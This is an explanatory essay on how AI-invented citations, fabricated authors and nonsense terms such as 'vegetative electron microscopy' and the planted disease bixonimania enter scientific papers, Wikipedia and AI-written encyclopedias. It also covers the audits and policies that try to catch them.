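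Wikipedia's patrollers, who are supposed to check whether the subject of a new article is real, flagged most known hoaxes within an hour. Reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's argument and, like the editors who handled *dord*, tend to assume that someone earlier has checked that the material is real.

A journal's scientific impact is only a rough guide to its rate of invented references. In PubMed Central, the rate was markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear trend.

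### Why a second audit found far fewer

In May 2026 Topaz and colleagues published another large audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. They screened almost 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

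That is a tenfold rise in affected papers. The twelvefold rise in many headlines is for fabricated references. These reached 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or about 1.6 for each affected paper. The worst case that Topaz described to 林 was a 2025 paper in a cancer journal, in which 18 of the 30 references his team could check were fabricated. He was more worried by two authors whose names recurred on 11 papers that one journal published within a year. Those papers had 15 fabricated references among them, on unrelated subjects.

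Fabricated references were more common in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. 林 gives these as numbers of references, but they are more likely to be numbers of affected papers, because the audit as a whole found 16.4 fabricated references and 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. Part of the difference must arise because reviews cite more works. False references may also do more harm in reviews, because the writers of clinical guidelines rely on them.

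At the time of the audit, about 45 of the affected papers had been corrected or retracted, and the other 98.4 percent had not. Many of those were only weeks or months old, and PNAS took nine months to deal with its commentary, so some may eventually get a notice. But a reader who opened one of the affected papers in early 2026 would almost never have seen a warning.

Topaz and colleagues found about half as many fabricated references in three years as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in a single month. The gap is smaller when the two are compared as rates. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.014 percent of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27 percent is almost nineteen times as high, even though it is for an earlier month, when the problem should have been smaller.

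The main reason is that Topaz and colleagues had to identify each fabricated reference. They searched four databases, used a language model to screen out abbreviated titles and other formatting problems, and had people check results, which gave an accuracy of 91 percent. If the system had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications it reported. A system strict enough to avoid this will also miss many invented references.

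Zhao and colleagues could be less strict because subtracting the baseline removes ordinary failures. The weakness of their method is that the baseline can change over time. If the ordinary failure rate in PubMed Central had risen by 0.1 percentage points for an unrelated reason, more than a third of their 0.27 percent would be spurious.

The two teams also looked at different references. Topaz and colleagues started with over 125 million but checked only 97.1 million. If the rest were left out because their details were incomplete or matched no record, invented references were probably over-represented among them. It seems best to treat the 4,046 identified cases as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rough estimate of the total, which could be too high or too low.

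Checking references by hand gives smaller but more reliable counts. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined suspicious references from computing-education conferences and counted one as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no matching publication and some of its details were demonstrably false. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest of the meetings they discuss, they confirmed 3 hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The 17 appeared in 2.3 percent of that year's papers. They also cite Sakai and colleagues, who found that the number of papers with hallucinated references at three major language-processing conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Many of those papers' authors study language models, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be the main cause.

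Denny and colleagues' definition covers some errors that a search by title would miss. One reference they reproduce has the title of a real 2023 paper, but a different year and three different authors, who seem never to have published together. Of 828 references they found whose authors did not match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper itself and wrong only in the publisher's data, so a program that relied on that data would have counted these as the authors' errors.

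### Invented authors

Some of the names on invented references belong to real people. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the authors cited on arXiv to existing profiles, and found that those on hallucinated references were 22 percent less likely to match one. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 69 percent more publications than those named on comparable real references, so prominent scientists get credit for papers they never wrote, and they may not find out. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Sarah S. Richardson, a professor, learned of a hallucinated citation involving her work when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her. The headline's praise for the editor suggests that few others do this.

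Other recurring names belong to nobody in the field. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models from three companies to make up researchers and other experts, using 30 prompts for each test. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers. When asked for a pair, it gave both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23 percent of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93 percent of answers, often with Lena Petrova, while GPT models tended to use Elara Voss, without regularly pairing it with another name.

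A model that picks probable pieces of text will produce the same few names repeatedly, and once it has written one name of a pair, the other becomes more probable. The percentages are rough, since 23 percent of 30 answers is only seven. The rates also change between versions, and by Claude Opus 4.7, Elena Vasquez was down to 10 percent.

Some of these names also appear as authors on academic papers. Brzozowski and Chung found one ResearchGate profile, verified through a university email address, with 35 uncited papers on subjects from oil refining to radiography. One paper, about farmers' access to markets, lists Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors, although the two names come from different companies' models.

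The largest group was on Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory, where researchers can deposit papers and data. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles that had appeared with the invented authors, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title is in Crossref, the main register of journal articles. Both have websites that publish PDFs, but one of the serial numbers on them belongs to a genuine Chinese journal with a similar name.

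The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers that their authors had deposited, and Brzozowski and Chung classified the other 1,655 as fabricated. These listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99 percent entered the register in March and April 2026, which points to an automated upload. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though nobody had searched for her name. None of the other most frequent names, such as Liam Chen with 74, had stood out in the tests of the models.

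The evidence of fabrication is stronger for the journals and dates than for each author, because Brzozowski and Chung did not trace every person named. They acknowledge that some names they treat as invented could belong to real researchers. Putting a real researcher's name on a paper with a false date in a non-existent journal would be a different kind of fraud.

### What a DOI proves

Each of the 1,655 Zenodo records has a genuine DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent label that a reader can enter in a web browser to reach a document or dataset. An organization such as a publisher or repository obtains DOIs through a registration agency, which stores each label, the web address it leads to and a description that the organization supplies. Journal publishers usually use Crossref, and Zenodo uses DataCite.

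A working DOI proves that somebody registered a document and that the DOI leads to it, but not that anyone reviewed the document or that its listed authors exist. On Zenodo, the uploader enters the document's description, including the publication date and journal name. Zenodo then immediately registers the DOI with DataCite, even if the description is false.

This makes looking up identifiers, a common check, unreliable. Looking up ISBNs exposed the Bicholim conflict, and looking up a DOI will expose an invented reference if the DOI leads nowhere. But the Zenodo papers' DOIs lead to PDFs with the right titles and authors, which a hurried reader would take as confirmation.

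The uploader does not control every field, though. DataCite's server records when it registered each DOI, and nobody can backdate that entry. A paper dated 2021 whose DOI was registered in March 2026 isn't necessarily false, because researchers often deposit old work, but then there should be an earlier version at the publisher. The six genuine papers had a publisher's DOI and a link to it, whereas all 1,655 others lacked the link. Brzozowski and Chung call this a perfect filter, and it was for their search, but six genuine papers are too few to show that it would work elsewhere on Zenodo, where a legitimate report may never have had another publisher.

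### Whether later papers cite the same invention

An invented reference would become entrenched, as *phantomnation* did, if later authors copied it from the first paper to cite it. The misprint model suggests that many authors copy references from other papers without consulting the cited works. So far there is little direct evidence about invented works.

Google Scholar has entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Most of the evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the share of references with such an entry and no traceable publication rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections they checked. Old books and obscure reports also produce such entries, but there is no obvious reason for citations of those to have surged in 2024.

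An invented title can appear in two papers without anyone copying it. A preprint and its published version may both list it, which must happen often if journals leave 85 percent of such references in place. One team may use the same faulty list in several papers. Two unconnected researchers may get the same title from the same model, just as they might both get the name Elena Vasquez. A match is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it was for *esquivalience*. To show copying, a researcher would have to find later papers that repeat an invented reference and also cite the paper where it first appeared.

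Evidence from the other studies is even weaker. Topaz told 林 that papers with fabricated references are still cited, but those citations are to the papers themselves, not to the invented works. Brzozowski and Chung found in May 2026 that Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the Zenodo records, and that the records had not yet appeared in the citation lists of the real papers they cite.

If authors begin to repeat invented titles, Zhao and colleagues' method may miss some of them. In the last step of their search, they accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar gave consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title. This rule is reasonable for an old book that no catalogue lists, since scholars who cite it have presumably seen a copy, but an invented title would pass too if enough papers had cited it.

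## How AI-written errors enter encyclopedias and dictionaries

Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, found few invented references in the AI-written Wikipedia articles described in its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, though it had expected many. Most of the footnotes cited real works on the right subject, but those works often did not contain the information attributed to them.

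AI-written errors can enter a reference work when an editor pastes a model's output into an article, cites a website that a model wrote, or uses a model to translate an article. A company can also have a model write a whole encyclopedia.

### Pasted text with real footnotes

Researchers estimate how much AI text Wikipedia contains by using detectors, programs that flag passages resembling the output of language models. Bayer (2024), in *“As many as 5%” of new English Wikipedia articles*, reviews a study of 2,909 articles from August 2024, in which two detectors flagged up to 5 percent. The researchers had set the detectors to flag no more than 1 percent of older articles, so perhaps a fifth of the flags were false, though the detectors must also have missed some AI text. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, a 2026 paper, gives a lower figure, an impact of about 1 percent in certain categories.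 Both estimates could be right, because new articles are only a small part of the encyclopedia.

Neither estimate shows whether the text is accurate. In 2025 Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, used Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles that the organization's participants had created since 2022. It flagged 178, or 5.8 percent, and none of these dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

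Only 7 percent of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had fake sources. More than two-thirds failed verification, which means that the cited source did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed.

The low number of fake sources fits Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely invent citations. A chatbot can find a suitable book and still write a sentence that isn't based on it. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 panel at which Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down."

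A sentence that fails verification may still be true, so the two-thirds figure is not the share of articles with false statements. Most of the failed sentences presumably contained no fabricated terms. But if a model invents a name and cites a real book for it, the name is harder to catch than Jar'Edo Wens, which had no sources, because an editor who checks only that the book exists will find that it does.

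The study's main weakness is that Wiki Education gives no failure rate for articles that Pangram did not flag. Human writers also misread sources and attach footnotes to the wrong sentence, and the staff knew they were reading suspect articles. A blind check of flagged and unflagged articles would show how much of the problem comes from AI. Still, it seems unlikely that nearly every cited sentence would fail verification in a typical article by a student who has read the sources.

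The staff proposed deleting several articles because a model had made up their contents entirely, but other editors withdrew some of them from the deletion process. Those editors may have disagreed about AI text in general, or they may have thought a tidy article with respectable footnotes was worth saving.

### How often the detector is wrong

The AI-text detector Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary prose. According to Wiki Education, researchers ran Pangram on its students' edits from 2015 up to the release of ChatGPT, and the detector classed all of them as human-written. False alarms can be more common on other kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that, for web pages from before commercial language models, an open version of Pangram gave a substantially higher share of AI text than the researchers' corrected estimate. Wiki Education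 also had false alarms on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose.

Missed AI text is a bigger problem. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from websites already known for AI-written material. Pangram missed 33 articles, or 31.4 percent, and GPTZero missed 32. They disagreed about 19 articles and both missed another 23, so an editor who used both would still not have caught those. These figures assume that AI wrote all 105 articles. If people wrote some of them, the detectors did better than the figures suggest.

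If Pangram missed the same share of Wiki Education's articles, about 260 of the 3,078 contained AI text, rather than the 178 it flagged. Nobody has checked the sources of the other 80 or so because those articles haven't been identified.

People are not a good substitute for the software. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90 percent of the time when judging whether a model had written an article. If one new article in twenty is AI-written and these users are equally accurate on both kinds, they will wrongly tag about two human-written articles for every AI-written one they catch.

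Wiki Education checks the sources when text is flagged as possibly AI-written. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to quote the passage behind each claim. The text can return if that person succeeds. This is a good test for a fabricated term, since nobody can quote a sound source about something that does not exist, but it takes far longer than generating the text did.

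Since mid-2025, Wiki Education has also run participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailed those whose text it flags. In autumn 2025, 5 percent of its 6,357 new editors had flagged text in live articles, compared with the 25 percent it had expected from the earlier trend. The share of students' added content that Pangram flags has fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10 percent. The warnings probably helped, but there was no comparison group. Students who know about a detector also have a reason to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

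Some of the passages Pangram flagged in students' work came from existing Wikipedia articles. The students had copied a section to work on, and it already contained AI-written text.

### Machine-written pages as sources

Checking a sentence against its source does not protect against AI-written errors if a model wrote the source. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. The editors who added those references may have written all their own text and summarized the pages correctly.

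Wikipedia has a guideline against citing AI-generated material, but editors can follow it only if they recognize such material, which is common on the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about one in four web pages that an automated program could reach in August 2026 contained AI-generated text.

The 30,000 references can't be counted as 30,000 errors, because some of the pages may be accurate and some of the sites may have been genuine publications when editors first cited them. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) describes a moderation tool that Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, is developing with Next to deal with these sites. A program can check references against a list of known sites quickly because it only has to compare web addresses, but it will miss sites too new to be on the list.

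### What a book number can reveal

Invalid ISBNs exposed the Bicholim conflict in 2012, and the same check can catch some of a model's inventions. A modern ISBN has thirteen digits, of which the last is a check digit that depends on the other twelve. To work it out, multiply the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results. For a number that begins 978-0-306-40615, the sum is

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93.

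The check digit brings the total up to the next multiple of ten, so here it must be 7. If 978-0-306-40615 is followed by any other digit, a program can reject the number without looking up the book.

The check catches every mistake in a single digit, because none changes the total by a multiple of ten, but it misses some swaps. If a typist reverses the 6 and the 1 in 40615, the total falls from 100 to 90, so 978-0-306-40165-7 still passes.

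The ISBN check digit is meant to catch typing errors, and it is less reliable against invented numbers. If a model makes up the digits at random, one number in ten will pass by chance. Three such numbers have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all passing, so an invented article with a long book list is quite likely to include an ISBN that fails the check. But a model may also attach the real ISBN of one book to the title of another, which always passes. To catch this, someone has to look up the number in a catalogue and compare the titles.

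Most of the articles that Wiki Education flagged would have passed even a full catalogue search, because their sources were real. Checking a book's ISBN cannot show whether page 40 supports the sentence that cites it.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair AI text on the English Wikipedia. According to 林, the project's guide advises them to start with suspicious wording or formatting, then check whether the sources support the sentences and what else the same editor has added. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists typical features of such text but warns that human writing can have them too, since models learned from it.

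In August 2025 Wikipedia editors adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets an administrator delete some AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, it covers pages that "could only plausibly have been generated by large language models" and that no person seems to have reviewed properly. A volunteer quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that Wikipedia needed to be able to delete bogus pages as quickly as people could generate them.

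According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the evidence for speedy deletion can be a leftover phrase such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", a citation of a non-existent paper, or a source on an unrelated subject. 林 adds that a high score from a detector is not enough. The rule therefore works best against people who did not read what they pasted. An article with no leftover chatbot phrases and a list of real, relevant sources avoids the most obvious grounds for speedy deletion, even if none of the sources supports the text.

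By November 2025 the English Wikipedia had a guideline on writing articles with large language models. The early version ruled out only generating new articles "from scratch", so editors could still add AI text to existing ones. On 20 March 2026 editors accepted a broader version. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that reports about language models had been overwhelming the volunteers.

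Wikipedia's current guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate.

The ban changes what an editor has to prove to remove an AI-written paragraph from an old article. Under the earlier guideline, the editor had to show that something was wrong with the paragraph. Now it is enough to show that a model wrote it, which can still be difficult because the ban does not help anyone recognize AI text.

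Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a series of edits without reviewing each one. They can do this only if the person who made the edits is inactive, has been blocked for AI use, or agrees to the removal, or if editors have agreed on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. If that person is the only significant contributor to an article, a volunteer can propose deleting it. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks that the conditions apply and deletes the article.

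Anyone can reverse such a removal, but they must first review the text and its sources and take responsibility for them. The volunteers who clean up therefore no longer have to spend hours checking text that took minutes to generate. However, some accurate text will disappear because nobody cares enough to check it.

This process depends on Wikipedia's record of who wrote what, which the unsigned *Appletons' Cyclopædia* lacked. An editor who finds one bad article can use the record to check the account's other edits, as happened in Magnus's experiment. The record is less useful against someone who opens a new account for every article.

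### Errors that come in with a translation

The English Wikipedia still permits AI-assisted translation, although Wiki Education advises its participants against it. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that translators who use AI must be fluent enough in the languages involved. AI translation can also introduce a problem that Wikipedia's guideline warns about in editing, where a model changes the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it.

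Suppose an accurate German article has a footnote to a German book. A model translates the article into English and changes "may have founded the town" to "founded the town". The footnote stays the same, so the new sentence cites a real book that supports only the weaker claim. A reviewer who compares the two articles could catch this, but someone who reads only the English version would need to find the book and read German.

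Translation can also create a name. If English has no settled term for a foreign custom or office, a model will probably translate the foreign term literally, and the result can look like an established expression. Human compilers did much the same in Kenkyūsha's dictionary when they translated *kusege* as "vicious hair". If such a phrase became the title of a Wikipedia article, it would look like the normal English name, and other writers might adopt it, as they did "Brazilian aardvark".

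Foreign-language sources can hide errors even in articles that aren't translations. 林 describes an AI-written passage in the English article on *Estola albosignata*, a beetle species, that cited German and French works. The works exist, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. A reader without German or French who searched for the titles would have found them and might have checked no further.

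### Languages with few readers

Machine-made articles are common in some language editions of Wikipedia, and many predate ChatGPT. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. Traditional programs fill in fixed sentences from a table, such as a census. They copy any false entry in the table but do not invent villages that aren't in it. A language model can invent both a village and the words used to describe it.

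AI-written errors can build up in a reference work when few people can recognize and correct them, as happened on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, concluded that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all the articles, many of them with machine translation. In 2025 he asked for the edition to be closed, and the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed, partly because AI tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The edition never had the group of fluent volunteers needed to delete bad articles one at a time.

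Closing a whole edition removes its accurate articles along with the nonsense, though in this case the loss was probably small. Greenlandic speakers, who were best able to judge the articles, had mostly stayed away, while anyone with a translation program could add more.

Some printed, AI-made textbooks and phrasebooks for small languages, including Inuktitut and Abenaki, contain words that speakers do not recognize. The usual buyer is a learner, who doesn't yet know the words and so can't easily spot the invented ones. If the learner then uses an invented word in an exercise or a blog post, that creates another written example of it.

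Searching printed texts for independent uses, the usual test for a ghost word, works badly for a language that people mostly speak. Finding none in centuries of English printing is good evidence that an English word isn't real, but an empty search is weak evidence when many real words have never appeared in print. Someone has to ask fluent speakers, possibly from several places, since a word that is strange in one village may be normal in another.

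Rules on AI text also differ between Wikipedia's language editions. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of an AI tool on the Korean Wikipedia, notes that the German edition has considered an outright ban, while policies elsewhere have developed unevenly. The Chinese edition has pages for a clean-up project, but some are still placeholders, according to 林.

### Encyclopedias that a model writes

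In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model. *To wiki, perchance to groki* (Bayer and Mitchsavl, 2026) explains that the company wanted to counter what it saw as bias on Wikipedia. At launch, readers could report a mistake but could not edit an article. On Wikipedia, a reader who notices a false name can remove it in a minute and leave a public record of the reason.

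Audits of Grokipedia have focused on its citations. *What did Elon change?* (2025) sorted them by the ratings Wikipedia's editors give to frequently discussed sources.

| Wikipedia editors' rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

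Wikipedia cites reliable sources more than four times as often as unreliable ones, while Grokipedia cites them about 1.4 times as often. In Grokipedia, 5.5 percent of articles cite at least one blacklisted source, nine times the share in Wikipedia. Part of that difference may arise because Grokipedia's articles are longer and have more citations of every kind.

The comparison is also biased toward Wikipedia, because its editors wrote the ratings and try to follow them. *What did Elon change?* therefore also used outside ratings of websites, and again found that Grokipedia drew on very low-quality sources. More than four-fifths of the citations in both encyclopedias fall outside the three categories in the table, so the ratings don't cover most of what either one cites.

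*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared the types of sources that Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite. In 1,000 pairs of articles on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most, Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources. Heavily revised articles tend to be controversial, so the researchers repeated the test in September 2026 on 200 pairs from a list of core topics and found differences in the same direction. Grokipedia's share of academic sources was lower in 69 percent of the first group of pairs and 88 percent of the second. It also had fewer citations per thousand words in both groups, so more of its text has no source nearby for a reader to check.

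These audits show that Grokipedia relies on weaker sources, but a source's type or reputation doesn't show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Wiki Education's flagged articles would have done well in similar audits because their sources were mostly real and relevant. To find out how many names in Grokipedia are invented, someone would have to open the sources for a random sample of its articles, as Wiki Education's staff did.

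GPTKB, a research project, used no sources other than a single OpenAI model. It asked the model for facts about one subject, then about the names in the answer, and continued until it had roughly 100 million statements about 2.9 million subjects. The project was meant to show what the model had learned, and it was not intended to replace an encyclopedia.

The method can turn one invented name into several entries. If the model credits a real scientist with a colleague who never existed, the program asks about that colleague next. The model may then supply a birthplace, an employer and more colleagues, each of which can become another entry. A filter separated names from ordinary phrases, but an invented person's name would pass it. The entries will also tend to agree with one another because they all come from the same model, so checking them requires outside evidence. Even then, a web search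 that finds nothing may mean only that the person is obscure.

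## How a nonsense term gets into language models and back into print

No laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, but about two dozen scientific papers have used the phrase and several language models have produced it. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a specimen to form an image of its surface. *Vegetative* describes plant growth, or bacteria that are growing rather than forming spores, and makes no sense as a kind of microscopy.

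As far as anyone knows, the phrase began by accident. But a Swedish researcher invented *bixonimania*, a fake eye disease, in 2024 as an experiment to find out what chatbots would do with it.

### Two origins for one phrase

A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, published in the Springer Nature journal *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. In November 2022 the chemist posted a comment about it on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates scientific fraud. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with the phrase, most of them by teams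 that included authors from Iran.

Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a bad scan of a 1959 article printed in two columns. On one page, "vegetative" in the left column stands directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that reads straight across the page instead of down each column joins the words. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the error to the digitized text of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

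The Iranian authors may never have seen those papers. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, and they think a translation error put it there. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a small slip would turn a standard method into nonsense. Retraction Watch describes a correction that fits this explanation. The publisher MDPI changed the phrase in another article to "scanning electron microscopy", so that article seems to have been about a real instrument.

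If both explanations are right, two unrelated errors produced the same three words. The phrase in any given paper could therefore have come from the scan, a new error in Persian, or an earlier paper that contained either error.

### A definition supplied afterwards

Nicholas Wise, a fraud investigator at the University of Cambridge, matched the wastewater paper to a Persian-language advertisement on Telegram offering places on the paper's author list. Springer Nature looked into several articles and found problems such as compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. It retracted the wastewater paper in 2024. When Retraction Watch wrote about the case in early 2025, this was still the only retraction of a paper containing the phrase.

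Elsevier, another large publisher, at first defended the phrase. In February 2024, its journal *Industrial Crops and Products* published a paper on cellulose from agricultural waste that mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy" as a way to study bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief was content with the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov mocked this explanation because it would make bacterial cellulose a kind of vegetative structure. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

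Like John Styles with *kime*, the editor-in-chief supplied a meaning for a mistake. Readers who trust a text will usually find a meaning for a strange word in it. But no independent writer had used the phrase with that meaning before the journal had to defend it. If Elsevier had held to its position, a later lexicographer could have found both a definition and a published example.

### What the tests of language models showed

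Magazinov also suspected that a language model had learned the phrase from the scan, and that authors had then taken it from machine-written text. Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving several of them snippets of the 1950s papers and looking at how each one continued the text.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently completed the snippets with "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. With one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, also produced it. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so these results don't describe how current systems behave.

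Snoswell and colleagues then compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase had most likely come from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. They could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. The conclusion is reasonable, but they inferred it from a list that also included other collections. Searching the archive itself would have given better evidence, but Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes, and few researchers outside large companies have the computing power to work with it.

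The older models' failure also has two possible explanations. GPT-2's training data may not have included the phrase, or GPT-2 may have been trained on it without memorizing it. Larger models memorize more of their training data, and GPT-3 is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2.

A completion also doesn't prove that the completed words were in the training text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports experiments with two model families, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, using passages of about 1,000 characters that were certainly or almost certainly too recent for the models to have seen. The researchers gave the models extra training on texts that did not count as containing the passages under the usual test, which looks for shared runs of words. This training could make a model reproduce a passage word for word. The researchers chose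 the texts with the target passage in mind, which nobody did for GPT-3, so the simplest explanation is still that GPT-3 was trained on a faulty scan.

| Step in the account | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A program joined two columns of a scanned page | Digitized text of the 1950s papers | Shown |
| A slip in Persian put the phrase into papers | Two nearly identical words; one article corrected to "scanning" | Inferred, and likely |
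| GPT-3 and some later models could produce the phrase | Completion tests | Shown |
| GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl | OpenAI's list of training data; results from older models | Inferred |
| Authors took it from a model | More papers with the phrase in the 2020s | Inferred, and weakly |

The Queensland team's tests do not cover the last step of Magazinov's theory, in which language models put the phrase back into print, although Freethink writes that the team "seemingly" proved the theory. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3. The wastewater paper received its first PubPeer comment in the month ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have written it, although GPT-3 was already available in other ways. Authors could also have copied the phrase from earlier papers, as they copy misprinted citations.

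Snoswell and colleagues prompted with words from the original papers, which is a good way to test whether a model has retained a passage. But an author who wants a methods section would not normally enter half a sentence from the 1950s about bacterial cell walls. In response to an ordinary request, "scanning" would be a far more probable word before "electron microscopy", because so many papers use it. To connect a model to the published papers, someone would have to show that it also writes the phrase when given the kind of request authors make.

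### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, found that few of her students understood where language models get their information. She decided to plant a false disease and follow it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 about bixonimania, a supposed condition in which too much blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had also invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to give weight to both.

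One preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), gives a prevalence of roughly 1 in 90,000. The other, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which 50 people sat under a special lamp for up to twelve hours a day. Anyone who read it carefully would have seen that it was a joke. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and the title includes the phrase "an r-BS design". The text describes the participants as "made-up" three times. It credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, with funding the work "for its work in advanced trickery". Smithsonian magazine reports that the sentence "This entire paper is made up" appeared in at least one of the preprints.

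Readers needed a little knowledge to notice other clues. The lamp's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which run from green to red. The preprint assigns some participants to skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose types are numbered I to VI. Its references include three papers with *bixonimania* in their titles, two of them dated 2023, before the team had published the word anywhere. Those references made the disease seem to have a history, much as the label "obsolete and rare" did for *phantomnation*.

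Bixonimania reached a journal in November 2024, when Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. They found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. Right after discussing this finding, they cited the lamp trial and wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and that research on the mechanism was under way.

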